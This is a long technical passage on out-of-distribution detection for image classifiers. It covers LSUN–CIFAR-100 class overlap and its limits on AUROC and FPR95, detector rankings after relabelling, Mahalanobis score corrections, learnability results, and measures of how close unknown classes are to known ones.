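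The CIFAR-100 count of 2,429 images, or 24.3%, also depends on how prominent an object has to be. If the ten LSUN categories supply 1,000 test images each, bridges account for at most 1,000 of the 2,429. The other 1,429 or more must come from elsewhere, most likely furnished rooms. But bedrooms, living rooms, dining rooms, restaurants, conference rooms and classrooms would together supply 6,000 images, nearly all of which should contain a bed, couch, table or chair. A stricter or looser judge could therefore arrive at a very different number.

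### Comparing class names in WordNet

Kim and colleagues, who used LSUN-FIX as a far-OOD set, report that no LSUN class overlaps with CIFAR-100. They compared class names using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with specific terms under more general ones. They extracted the part of WordNet that contains the CIFAR-100 classes and removed any far-OOD class whose name matched an entry in that part.

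This is wrong for bridge, which Kim and colleagues themselves list as a CIFAR-100 class in the superclass of large man-made outdoor things, along with castle, house, road and skyscraper. Their rule, as they describe it, should have removed LSUN's bridge images.

Kim and colleagues picked two classes at random from each superclass as known and used the other three as near-OOD, so bridge had a 40% chance of being known. If bridge is known, the LSUN bridges aren't outliers. If it isn't, they are near-OOD outliers, because Kim and colleagues define a near-OOD class as one that shares a superclass with a known class, and two of the five classes in bridge's superclass, large man-made outdoor things, are always known. In either case, the LSUN bridges should not be in the far-OOD set.

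Even a perfect comparison of class names would not have removed the bedroom images, because "bedroom" and "bed" are different words for different things. Kim and colleagues used stricter rules for other datasets. From Tiny ImageNet, they also removed classes that WordNet places below a CIFAR-100 class, such as school bus below bus. This eliminated 42 of its 200 classes. In their ImageNet benchmark, they removed a far-OOD class if a word in its name matched an ImageNet class or a close WordNet relative of one, which left 82 of the 365 Places365 categories. ImageNet has many more classes than CIFAR-100, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but a finding of "no overlap" depends on the rule used to check for it.

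### How overlap limits AUROC and FPR95

If some of the supposed outliers show known classes, even a perfect detector will get an imperfect benchmark score. Let $q$ be the share of the outlier set that shows known classes. Assume that the detector scores every true outlier below every CIFAR-100 image, and that its scores for the overlapping images have the same distribution as its scores for CIFAR-100 images.

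In each pair of images that AUROC compares, the supposed outlier is a true one with probability $1-q$, and the known image always wins. With probability $q$, the supposed outlier shows a known class, and the known image wins half the time. This gives

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1-\frac{q}{2}$$

For FPR95, the threshold accepts 95% of the known images, so it also accepts 95% of the overlapping ones. It can reject all the true outliers, and the lowest possible value is

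$$\text{FPR95} = 0.95\,q$$

Yang and colleagues treated a share $q=0.2429$ of LSUN images as known. At that share, the best possible AUROC is about 87.9% and the best possible FPR95 is about 23.1%. Other ways of counting known images give very different limits. The first and last rows below are rough estimates that assume equal numbers of images from each LSUN category.

| Images counted as showing a known class | Share of LSUN | Best AUROC | Best FPR95 |
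|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges only | 10% | 95.0% | 9.5% |
| The images Yang and colleagues relabelled | 24.29% | 87.9% | 23.1% |
| Bridges and all rooms that normally contain a bed, couch, table or chair | 70% | 65.0% | 66.5% |

If bridge is one of the 40 known classes in the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, the first row applies to their LSUN-FIX test. MSP had an AUROC of 70.50% on that test, so the LSUN bridge images alone can't account for most of the errors.

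Some published results are better than the middle row should allow. Kim and colleagues quote a Mahalanobis AUROC of 98.2% for CIFAR-100 and LSUN. If the detector ranked all the true outliers perfectly, a CIFAR-100 image must have outscored an overlapping LSUN image about 92.6% of the time, since 24.29% of the LSUN images overlap and $0.7571 + 0.2429 \times 0.926 \approx 0.982$. If it ranked the true outliers less than perfectly, that rate must be even higher.

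The detector gave low scores to LSUN images that show CIFAR-100 classes, most likely because it was responding to the way the images were shrunk. Yang and colleagues were suspicious of near-perfect benchmark scores for this reason. A detector that judged images only by what they show would have done worse on the benchmark.

### What relabelling did to the detector rankings

Yang and colleagues corrected one test in stages, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, and tracked four detectors as they did so: ODIN, the energy score, MCD and their own method, UDG. MCD trains two classifiers on top of one network to disagree about sample outliers. UDG trains on a mixed set of unlabelled images and groups all the training images by similar features. If more than 80% of a group comes from one known class, UDG adds the group's unlabelled images to that class. It trains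 the classifier to be uncertain about the remaining unlabelled images.

They started with the standard test images, which earlier researchers had shrunk with nearest-neighbour interpolation. Then they switched to Tiny ImageNet's validation images, because these have the class labels needed for relabelling. Next they shrank the images with bilinear interpolation instead, and finally they relabelled the overlapping images as known. The table gives FPR95 at each stage.

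| Detector | Standard test | Validation images | Bilinear shrinking | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 0.01% | 59.1% | 61.5% | 68.6% |
| ODIN | 0.46% | 14.3% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Energy | 1.56% | 22.8% | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| UDG | 12.3% | 18.3% | 43.7% | 48.3% |

The final ranking is the exact reverse of the original one. The order had already reversed after the change to bilinear shrinking, and relabelling, the last step, made every detector worse by 5 to 7 points without changing the order. UDG's first place also needs some caution, because Yang and colleagues trained it on Tiny ImageNet's own training images in their main experiments.

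Because the last step changed only the labels, it can also test the assumption that overlapping images score exactly like known ones. Yang and colleagues moved 1,207 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images out of the outlier set. If those images had scored like CIFAR-10 images, ODIN would have accepted 95% of them. Removing them should then have lowered its FPR95 from 49.9% to about 43.7%, but it rose to 55.0%.

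The relabelled images must therefore tend to score lower than CIFAR-10 images. Once they count as known, the threshold has to drop to accept 95% of known images, so more outliers are accepted too. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) supports this by showing that dogs from CIFAR-10 and dogs from Tiny ImageNet lie at very different distances from the average features of the dog class.

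Real detectors can exceed 87.9% by giving low scores to beds and bridges from LSUN. The assumption behind that figure may still fit LSUN better than Tiny ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the earlier calculation gives an accuracy of about 72% on the relabelled Tiny ImageNet images, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10's own. The accuracies for LSUN and CIFAR-100 are closer, at 74% and 77%, but a detector may still give correctly classified LSUN images lower scores than CIFAR-100 images.

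Yang and colleagues reported how six detectors, all with a ResNet-18, performed on LSUN after relabelling and bilinear shrinking, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. They did not publish the same stage-by-stage comparison for this pairing. One of the six detectors, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain on extra images that stand in for outliers.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
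| ODIN | 80.57% | 78.22% |
| Energy | 84.51% | 77.66% |
| MSP | 83.03% | 77.31% |
| Outlier exposure | 83.53% | 77.10% |
| UDG | 78.70% | 76.79% |
| MCD | 86.08% | 74.05% |

UDG has the best FPR95 but only the fifth-best AUROC, behind plain MSP. Five of the six detectors have AUROCs within 1.5 points of each other, so AUROC gives little reason to prefer one of these five over another.

LSUN remains hard to reject even after the overlapping images are counted as known. With the remaining 7,571 images as unknowns, MSP's AUROC is 77.31%, slightly lower than on CIFAR-10 (78.33%) and Tiny ImageNet (77.85%), the two sets that OpenOOD v1.5 labels near-OOD. Overlap accounts for only some of the errors in the usual test.

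### Is a bedroom photograph a picture of a bed?

Yang and colleagues would judge an image only by its class, so a bed from LSUN should count the same as a bed from CIFAR-100. In their example, a classifier that learned to recognize cars from CIFAR should also accept cars from ImageNet, and a detector that rejects them would be of little use in a real vehicle. Bitterwolf and colleagues go further and define an outlier as an image with no known class anywhere in it, even in the background.

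They also argue that the usual scoring penalises better classifiers. One of their examples is a picture of a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with some oranges in the background. A vision transformer, the stronger of the two networks they compare, recognises the oranges and accepts the image. A ResNet-50 classifies the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector rejects the image. The benchmark counts the transformer's acceptance as an error and the ResNet's rejection as correct.

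The flying fox also illustrates the case against this view. The main subject of the picture is an animal that the classifier has never learned, and the user can't tell that from the answer "orange". Similarly, someone who asked what an LSUN bedroom photograph showed would expect the answer "a bedroom", which is not a CIFAR-100 class. A living room may also contain a couch, a table, a lamp and a television, but the classifier can return only one label, and none of the four describes the picture.

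*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) distinguishes near outliers, which look like known images but differ in meaning, from shifted images, which look different but have a similar meaning. Under these definitions, a tower that looks like a skyscraper is a near outlier, and an LSUN bridge in an unfamiliar setting is a shifted image. A bedroom could be either, depending on whether the bed or the whole room determines its meaning.

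In practice, a classifier's purpose can settle whether it should reject a bedroom photograph. Kim and colleagues point out that a classifier for dogs and cats does not need to reject an unfamiliar breed of dog, but a classifier for dog breeds does. Similarly, a program that detects furniture should accept the bedroom, while one that sorts photographs by their main subject should reject it. Benchmark designers have to decide whether the bedroom should be accepted or rejected, and that decision determines which answers count as errors.

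| Response to a bedroom photograph | If it counts as "bed" | If it counts as a new scene class | If the benchmark leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it as "bed" | Correct | Error | No effect |
| Accepts it as "couch" | Correct detection, wrong class | Error | No effect |
| Rejects it | Error | Correct | No effect |

Bitterwolf and colleagues chose to leave such images out. They first checked 400 random images from each of the commonly used outlier sets for ImageNet. One set contained Places images from 50 categories thought to be absent from ImageNet, yet 59.5% of the images showed an ImageNet class. They then built a new set, NINCO, of 5,879 images in 64 classes, inspecting every image themselves and dropping any that contained a known object or were ambiguous. They doubt that software could do this, because a program able to find all the known objects in difficult images would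 already have solved the problem that the benchmark is supposed to test. *OpenOOD* (2022), the forerunner of OpenOOD v1.5, also cleaned its data.

Removing contaminated images affects the scores differently from relabelling them. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed these images from their Places sample, FPR95 improved for both detectors they tested on a vision transformer, by 19.6% for MSP and 26.3% for the Mahalanobis score. In the Tiny ImageNet test by Yang and colleagues, relabelling made FPR95 worse because the detectors then had to accept the relabelled images. The two tests used different networks and datasets, but the opposite effects make sense because a detector no longer has to classify the removed images correctly.

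Applying the NINCO rule to LSUN, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, would leave few indoor photographs. It would remove nearly all bedrooms, dining rooms and classrooms, as well as every bridge and any picture with a person in it. The remaining images would mostly be towers and churches, which contain no known class but can look a lot like CIFAR-100's skyscrapers and castles.

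## Why a classifier accepts outliers that resemble its known classes

Most of LSUN's tower and church images show no CIFAR-100 class, so a classifier that accepts one of them as "skyscraper" or "castle" makes a real error, which better resizing and relabelling can't remove. Such errors happen because training teaches a network to tell the known classes apart, and it can do that without learning where any class ends.

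### What training rewards

For a training image whose correct class is $y$, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The training loss falls as the correct logit rises relative to the others. Every training image belongs to a known class, so the loss never penalizes confidence on images that belong to none. The network might identify skyscrapers by straight vertical edges, rows of windows and sky on both sides, since these features separate them from beavers, roses and most houses. A church tower has many of the same features, and training doesn't require the network to detect the steeple that distinguishes it from a skyscraper.

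*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) illustrates this with a linear model of two classes. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and an image is $x = y\,a + s$, where $a$ is the direction in which the classes differ and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The model computes features $Ax$ and a logit $w^{\top}Ax$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^{\top}Ax}\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert A\rVert^2\right)$$

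The second term penalises large weights. Weights that respond to directions perpendicular to $a$ increase the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best solution drops them. If an outlier differs from a known image only by a shift $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, then $A\delta$ is about zero and the two images have almost the same features.

For example, suppose each image has two measurements, and one class lies at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). The second measurement is always zero in training, so its weight has no effect on the training predictions, and the penalty pushes that weight to zero. An outlier at (1, 50) then gets the same logit as a known image at (1, 0), even though it is far from all the training data.

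The effect should be weaker in a CIFAR-100 classifier. To tell a beaver from an otter and a maple from an oak, it needs many features that a two-class model could ignore, and some of these will also distinguish outliers from the known classes.

Detectors trained without class labels can also have loose boundaries. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues (2022) tested detectors that learn from a single CIFAR-10 class. Two leading detectors lost about 20 points of AUROC when the outliers came from the nearest CIFAR-100 class instead of the other CIFAR-10 classes. For example, a detector trained on cats may reject cars but still accept tigers. The 20-point drop probably overstates the effect of similarity, because Mirzae and colleagues defined the "nearest" class as the one with the lowest AUROC.

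### An outlier with familiar features

Suppose a classifier is trained only on skyscrapers, castles and beavers, and is then given two outliers. The first is a church tower, which has most of the features that the network uses to recognize skyscrapers. The second is a close-up of a kitchen worktop, which has few features of any known class. The logits below are invented and are listed in the order skyscraper, castle, beaver.

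| Outlier | Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church tower | 6, 2, 1 | 0.98 | 6.0 |
| Kitchen worktop | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | 2.7 |

For the tower, the exponentials of the logits are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 413.5. MSP is 403.4 divided by 413.5, or about 0.98, and the energy score is the logarithm of 413.5, or about 6.02. A threshold of 0.9 on MSP or 5 on the energy score would reject the worktop and accept the tower.

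The energy score doesn't help with the tower because of how the two scores are related:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \max_c z_c(x) - \log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)$$

When MSP is close to 1, its logarithm is close to zero, so the energy score almost equals the top logit. The tower's skyscraper features have raised that logit.

The energy score keeps its advantage over MSP when an outlier's logits are small overall. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example in which a house number had an MSP of 0.99 and an energy score of 7.11, compared with 1.0 and 11.19 for a known image. But if a real skyscraper has the same logits as the tower, no score computed from logits can separate them.

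Results on CIFAR-100 fit this account, though the differences are small. *OODD* (2025) reports that the energy score, tested on OpenOOD's ResNet-18 networks, has an average AUROC of 80.91% on near-OOD sets and 79.77% on far-OOD sets. These averages are higher than the MSP averages Zhang and colleagues found on the same benchmark, by 2.0 points on the far sets but only 0.6 on the near ones.

### Which known classes get the probability

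Kim and colleagues examined which known classes a network assigns probability to when given an image from an unknown class. They trained the network on two classes from each CIFAR-100 superclass and held out the other three. For each unknown class, they averaged the softmax probabilities over all its images and displayed the averages as a heat map.

The classifier assigned images from unknown CIFAR-100 classes relatively high probabilities of belonging to known classes in the same superclass. For instance, if otter is a known class and beaver is not, beaver images should raise the probability of "otter". The shared-feature account predicts this, because beavers often share the features that separate otters from trees, buses and people.

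Images from a dataset of surface textures share no superclass with the known classes, yet the classifier assigned much of their probability to a single class, "forest". Kim and colleagues conclude that a softmax classifier doesn't reliably have low confidence on images far from its training data. They don't explain why the probability went to "forest". At 32 by 32 pixels, a forest photograph is mostly irregular fine detail with no main object, so a network may be able to recognise forests from texture alone. A close-up of an unrelated rough surface could then have the features of "forest".

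The heat map shows only averages, so a probability of 0.4 for "forest" could mean that every texture image gets 0.4, or that four in ten get nearly 1 and the rest get nearly 0. However, the AUROCs also suggest that a difference in meaning does little to help the classifier reject outliers. MSP's AUROC was 72.16% on the held-out CIFAR-100 classes and 70.69% on the textures.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged the predictions of five networks, a method called a deep ensemble. AUROC on the held-out classes rose to 75.54%, mainly because the ensemble was more confident about known images. Its probabilities for images from the held-out classes were about the same as a single network's. In a similar test on ImageNet, the ensemble was slightly more confident about near outliers than about the known images it misclassified.

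### The Mahalanobis score and its background correction

The Mahalanobis score uses the features directly, so it could in principle detect differences that the logits discard, but it still does badly on outliers that resemble the known classes. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) traced part of the problem to features that carry no information about class.

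Write $D_c(x)$ for the rescaled squared distance from an image's features to the average of class $c$, so that the ordinary score is $-\min_c D_c(x)$. To see where the distance comes from, Ren and colleagues split it into separate directions, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$D_c(x) = \sum_{d} \frac{\ell_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $\ell_d$ is the image's displacement from the class average along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance within the classes along that direction. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the outliers were clearly farther from the class average in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, known images and outliers had similar distances. Those directions still add a large amount to the total distance, and their random variation hides the difference in the first 120.

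The correction subtracts a background distance, which ignores the classes. Let $\mu_0$ be the average feature list of all the training images and $\Sigma_0$ their covariance around it. Then

$$D_0(x) = (h(x)-\mu_0)^{\top}\,\Sigma_0^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_0)$$

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_c \left(D_c(x) - D_0(x)\right)$$

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts $D_0$, the distance to the training set as a whole, from $D_c$, the distance to class $c$. If a feature is unrelated to class, its mean and variance are about the same within each class as over the whole training set. It therefore contributes almost equally to $D_c$ and $D_0$, and the subtraction mostly cancels it.

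Suppose two classes have averages of −2 and 2 along one useful direction, with a variance of 1 within each class. Across both classes, the average is 0 and the variance is 5. Another 500 directions are unrelated to class. A known image lies at 3 along the useful direction, and an outlier lies at 7.

| Part of the distance | Known image at 3 | Outlier at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| $D_c$, useful direction | 1 | 25 |
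| $D_c$, other 500 directions | about 500 | about 500 |
| $D_0$, useful direction | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| $D_0$, other 500 directions | same as in $D_c$ | same as in $D_c$ |
| $D_c - D_0$ | −0.8 | 15.2 |

If the 500 directions vary independently and follow bell curves, their total has a standard deviation of about 32. The outlier's extra 24 units are less than one standard deviation, so the plain distance ranks the two images correctly only about 70% of the time, while the relative distance always does. In a similar simulation, Ren and colleagues raised AUROC from 83.13% to 100% by using the relative distance.

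But an outlier at 2, exactly on a class average, would have a plain distance of zero in the useful direction, and neither score would distinguish it from a perfect known image. The correction removes irrelevant variation, but it can't add a feature that the network never learned.

All results below use CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The Wide ResNet was trained only on CIFAR-100. The other networks were pretrained on much larger datasets, and fine-tuning means further training on CIFAR-100. Networks without fine-tuning have no MSP result because they lack a CIFAR-100 output layer.

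| Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| Vision transformer, not fine-tuned | 67.19% | 79.91% | – |
| CLIP (learned from images and text), not fine-tuned | 71.40% | 81.83% | – |
| BiT (a large ResNet), not fine-tuned | 81.37% | 84.60% | – |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |

The correction adds 6.1 points for the Wide ResNet, but the Mahalanobis score is then only 0.9 points above MSP. For the fine-tuned transformer, the plain score is slightly better than the corrected one. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features unrelated to class, which would leave little to correct. They also report results for a fine-tuned BiT, but its two Mahalanobis figures are identical to those before fine-tuning, so one pair may be a copying error.

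In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues found that the correction brought a much larger improvement on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, from 58.69% to 80.15%, though MSP was still 0.1 points ahead. Ren and colleagues designed the corrected score for near outliers, but it beat MSP on the far-OOD sets instead, scoring 82.92%, about 5 points higher. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) confirms that the plain score performs poorly on near outliers, and reports that adjusting the covariance matrix improves both the plain and corrected scores.

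### Unusual features and new classes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) think such repairs can't solve the underlying problem, as they explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Feature-based detectors measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, while logit-based detectors measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. Neither measurement establishes whether the image belongs to a new class.

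To demonstrate the difference, they trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. They then tested it on dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. The network didn't need features that distinguish cats from dogs because it only had to separate one animal from two kinds of vehicle.

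In another test, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks. Dogs don't look like trucks, so this kind of error doesn't require any resemblance that a person would notice.

Low confidence can be just as misleading, because networks tend to be unsure about photographs that show objects from several known classes, as many ImageNet photographs do. Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the known images and tested logit-based scores against ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet pictures from classes outside the usual 1,000. The scores reached an AUROC of only about 60%. A CIFAR-100 picture that shows both a chair and a table could cause the same difficulty.

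#### Missing features and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues separated two causes of failure in feature-based detectors. They first trained a linear classifier on the features of both known images and outliers, although a real detector would not have the outliers in advance. They treated the classifier's errors as cases where the features contain no usable difference between the two. They then computed the Mahalanobis score using only the feature directions that worked best for a particular outlier set. On four ImageNet networks, this raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average.

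The best directions depended on the outlier set. Directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis score has to select directions without using outlier data, and on vision transformers it gave little or no improvement over the plain Mahalanobis score.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that one distance could work for all outliers. Ren and colleagues found the useful differences in high-variance directions, which the Mahalanobis score underweights. *Beyond the Class Subspace* proves that unscaled distance to the nearest training images can fail when the differences lie in low-variance directions instead.

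*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) finds that a classifier trained with labelled outliers separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 far better than detectors that don't use them. Irrelevant features may therefore matter more than missing ones for this pair of datasets.

#### Other remedies

One possible remedy is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboard and porcupine from CIFAR-100 as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

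Another remedy is to measure uncertainty about the network's weights, on the theory that it should make predictions less certain for inputs far from the training data. But this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. In a test with three known classes, more training data made outlier detection worse.

A third approach is to model the distribution of known images and reject any image with a low probability under that model. Even a perfect model may not give the best ranking of known images and outliers. Li and colleagues use an example in which known values follow a bell curve around 0 and outliers follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true probability density of the known values is the same at −2 and 2, so ranking by density makes both equally suspicious and gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. Ranking larger values as more suspicious gives 92.1%, but choosing that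 ranking requires knowing on which side the outliers lie.

#### The case for using these detectors anyway

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a detector that measures unusual features instead of new classes can still be useful if the two usually occur together. They should do so more often when a network has many classes to separate. A network trained on cats and two kinds of vehicle can recognise cats by their fur, but a CIFAR-100 network has to tell wolves, foxes and raccoons apart, so fur isn't enough. The plain Mahalanobis score reached 74.91% on CIFAR-10 outliers with the Wide ResNet, well above the 53.7% in the three-class test, though the two tests used different outliers and networks.

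Li and colleagues partly agree, saying that extensive pre-training on many classes usually improves detection because it gives the network more varied features. With ImageNet as the known classes, MSP accepted 83.2% of ImageNet-OOD images on a ResNet-18 and still accepted 56.2% on the largest DINOv2 network, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images.

Pre-training also makes it harder to say which classes are new to a network. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for networks whose pre-training data included the collection ImageNet-OOD was drawn from. The fine-tuned transformer's 94.42% on CIFAR-10 may have a similar explanation, since its earlier training probably included cats, dogs and trucks, even though its final list of labels did not.

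Their claim that some errors are irreducible relies on an estimate from a linear classifier on features from the last layer before the logits. A more flexible classifier might separate the same features, and earlier layers might contain differences that this layer has lost. Their experiments show that good accuracy on known classes doesn't guarantee good detection, but not that detection must fail on a particular pair of datasets such as CIFAR-100 and LSUN.

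### What learning theory can and cannot rule out

Learnability theory asks whether any method, given enough known images, could learn to reject outliers it has never seen. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of test images are outliers. A detector's error rate is then

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the share of known images it rejects and $R_{\text{out}}$ the share of outliers it accepts. Detection is learnable if some method can get as close as one likes to the lowest possible $R$, with high probability, for every combination of known images and outliers under consideration.

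*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) gives a necessary condition for learning out-of-distribution detection and proves that learning it is impossible in several settings. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) credits this line of work with showing that error-free detection is impossible in general when the known and unknown distributions overlap.

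Suppose half of all test images are outliers, and 10% of the images from known classes fall in a region where outliers also occur. Rejecting everything in that region wrongly rejects 5% of all test images. If 20% of outliers fall there, accepting everything wrongly accepts 10% of all test images, so rejection is better. If only 2% of outliers fall there, accepting everything wrongly accepts 1%, so acceptance is better. Both choices leave some errors. The training images include no outliers, so they are the same in both cases, and no method can tell from them which choice is better.

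This result doesn't prove that outliers are impossible to detect when a person can tell them apart from the known classes. If every photograph is clearly either a skyscraper or a church tower, the two distributions don't overlap. Fang and colleagues also note that some conditions in their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that a lack of overlap between known images and outliers is still not enough to make learning possible. Any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and without further assumptions a gap could contain known images or outliers. They therefore look for extra conditions that make learning possible, and they distinguish two kinds of success. In the weaker kind, the number of training images needed can depend on the distribution, while in the stronger kind, a single number is enough for every distribution under consideration.

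| Assumption | Weaker kind of learning | Stronger kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of more than a fixed distance between known images and outliers | Possible | Possible if the known images lie within a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and a smooth density for either the known images or the outliers | Possible | Possible if the known images lie within a region of limited size |
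| No overlap, and the known images fill a region without dents or holes | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, with the known images spread continuously | Possible | Impossible even in a region of limited size |

Under the gap condition, every outlier is more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible known image, so a detector can accept anything within $\tau$ of a training image and reject the rest. This detector never accepts an outlier, and it wrongly rejects fewer known images as the training set grows.

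But the number of images needed can be enormous. Covering a line of length 1 at intervals of 0.1 takes ten training points, while covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes 10 billion. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 values, each of which is a dimension. Real photographs occupy only a small part of that space, so this calculation greatly exaggerates the difficulty, but 50,000 training images may still leave large gaps.

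Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice than the pessimistic theorems imply because real datasets and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between known images and outliers. A gap that is obvious to a person may be missing from a network's features. If the network gives a church tower and a skyscraper the same features, the two overlap for any detector that uses only those features. How often this happens with LSUN depends on what the network has learned, so it has to be measured for each network.

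## Measuring how close an unknown class is to the known ones

If church towers are hard to reject because they look like skyscrapers, the outlier classes closest to the known ones should have the lowest AUROCs. Testing this requires a measure of closeness. Researchers have used the distance between classes in a hierarchy, how often a classifier confuses them, the visual attributes they share, and the detector's errors.

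### Steps in a class hierarchy

CIFAR-100's superclasses form a simple hierarchy, in which an unknown class either shares a superclass with a known class or doesn't. Beaver, rabbit and skyscraper are all in different superclasses, so by this measure a beaver is as far from a rabbit as it is from a skyscraper.

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, used a deeper hierarchy, the biological classification of species. They trained some networks on 745 bird species and others on 1,501 insect species, using photographs from iNat2021, a collection of 2.7 million pictures of 10,000 species. For each unknown species, they counted the steps up the hierarchy to the first group it shares with any known species.

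| Steps | Smallest group shared with a known bird | Unknown species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genus | 297 |
| 2 | Family | 180 |
| 3 | Order | 170 |
| 4 | Class (all birds) | 94 |
| 5 | Phylum (includes mammals) | 930 |
| 6 | Kingdom (includes insects) | 2,972 |
| 7 | None of these (plants and fungi) | 4,607 |

Lang and colleagues trained every network from scratch, so none could have been trained on the unknown species beforehand. Their main detection score was the maximum logit. On species one step away, its AUROC was 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. AUROC mostly rose with the number of steps but fell between six and seven, even though the species seven steps away, plants and fungi, are the least related to birds and insects. They suggest that plants often appear in the background of the training photographs, which could lead the network to score plants like known species.

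The best detector also depended on the distance. The maximum logit did best up to six steps, but for the plants and fungi, a score based on how much five networks disagreed did better. A benchmark with only distant outliers can therefore favour a detector that is not the best for close ones.

The distance between classes is separate from how finely the training labels divide them. Lang and colleagues trained networks to classify birds by species, genus, family or order, then tested them on birds from unknown orders. The network trained on order labels had an AUROC of 73.2%. Networks trained on finer labels did better, and species labels worked best, although the unknown birds were just as far from the known ones in every case. This fits the earlier explanation that a network with more classes to separate has to learn more features.

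The weakness of this measure is that a hierarchy records relationships between names rather than pictures. It works fairly well for animals because related species tend to look alike, though Lang and colleagues state this as an assumption. Everyday objects are harder. The ImageNet hierarchy, which comes from WordNet, has branches of uneven depth, so one step can be a large change in meaning in one branch and a small one in another, which is one reason Lang and colleagues give for not using it.

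### Confusion log probability

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure closeness from the pictures. They train five classifiers on the known and unknown classes together, with labels for both. Then they show the classifiers new images from the unknown classes and record how much probability goes to the known ones. For $N$ such images and $K$ known classes, the confusion log probability (CLP) is

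$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\bar{p}_c(x_i)\right)$$

Here $\bar{p}_c(x_i)$ is the probability that image $x_i$ belongs to known class $c$, averaged over the five classifiers. A mean probability of 0.10 for the known classes gives a CLP of about −2.3, and a mean of 0.001 gives about −6.9. A CLP nearer zero means the unknown images are closer to the known classes.

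The formula takes the average before the logarithm, so very different sets of images can have the same CLP. Suppose the classifiers are certain that ten images out of 100 show known classes and that the other 90 don't. The mean probability is 0.10, the same as if every image got a probability of 0.10. In the first case, a detector might easily reject 90 images but be unable to reject the other ten, while in the second, all 100 are slightly ambiguous.

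CLP can describe a whole dataset or a single class. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, Winkens and colleagues found values from −7.4 to −0.8 for the classes of CIFAR-100. These correspond to mean probabilities of about 0.06% and 45%, so one outlier set can contain both very distant and very close classes. Leopard, which resembles CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, has a CLP of −1.93, while oak tree has −5.34.

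#### How well CLP predicts AUROC

In plots of these CIFAR-100 classes, AUROC tends to fall as CLP rises. Winkens and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is unclear. Their network with ordinary training did worse than guessing on leopards.

The relationship is much weaker with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. Winkens and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that adds contrastive training and slightly softens the class labels. In contrastive training, the network learns to match altered copies of the same photograph and to separate them from other photographs. The researchers used a detection score similar to the Mahalanobis score for both networks.

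| Outlier set | CLP of its classes | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 63.9% | 78.3% |
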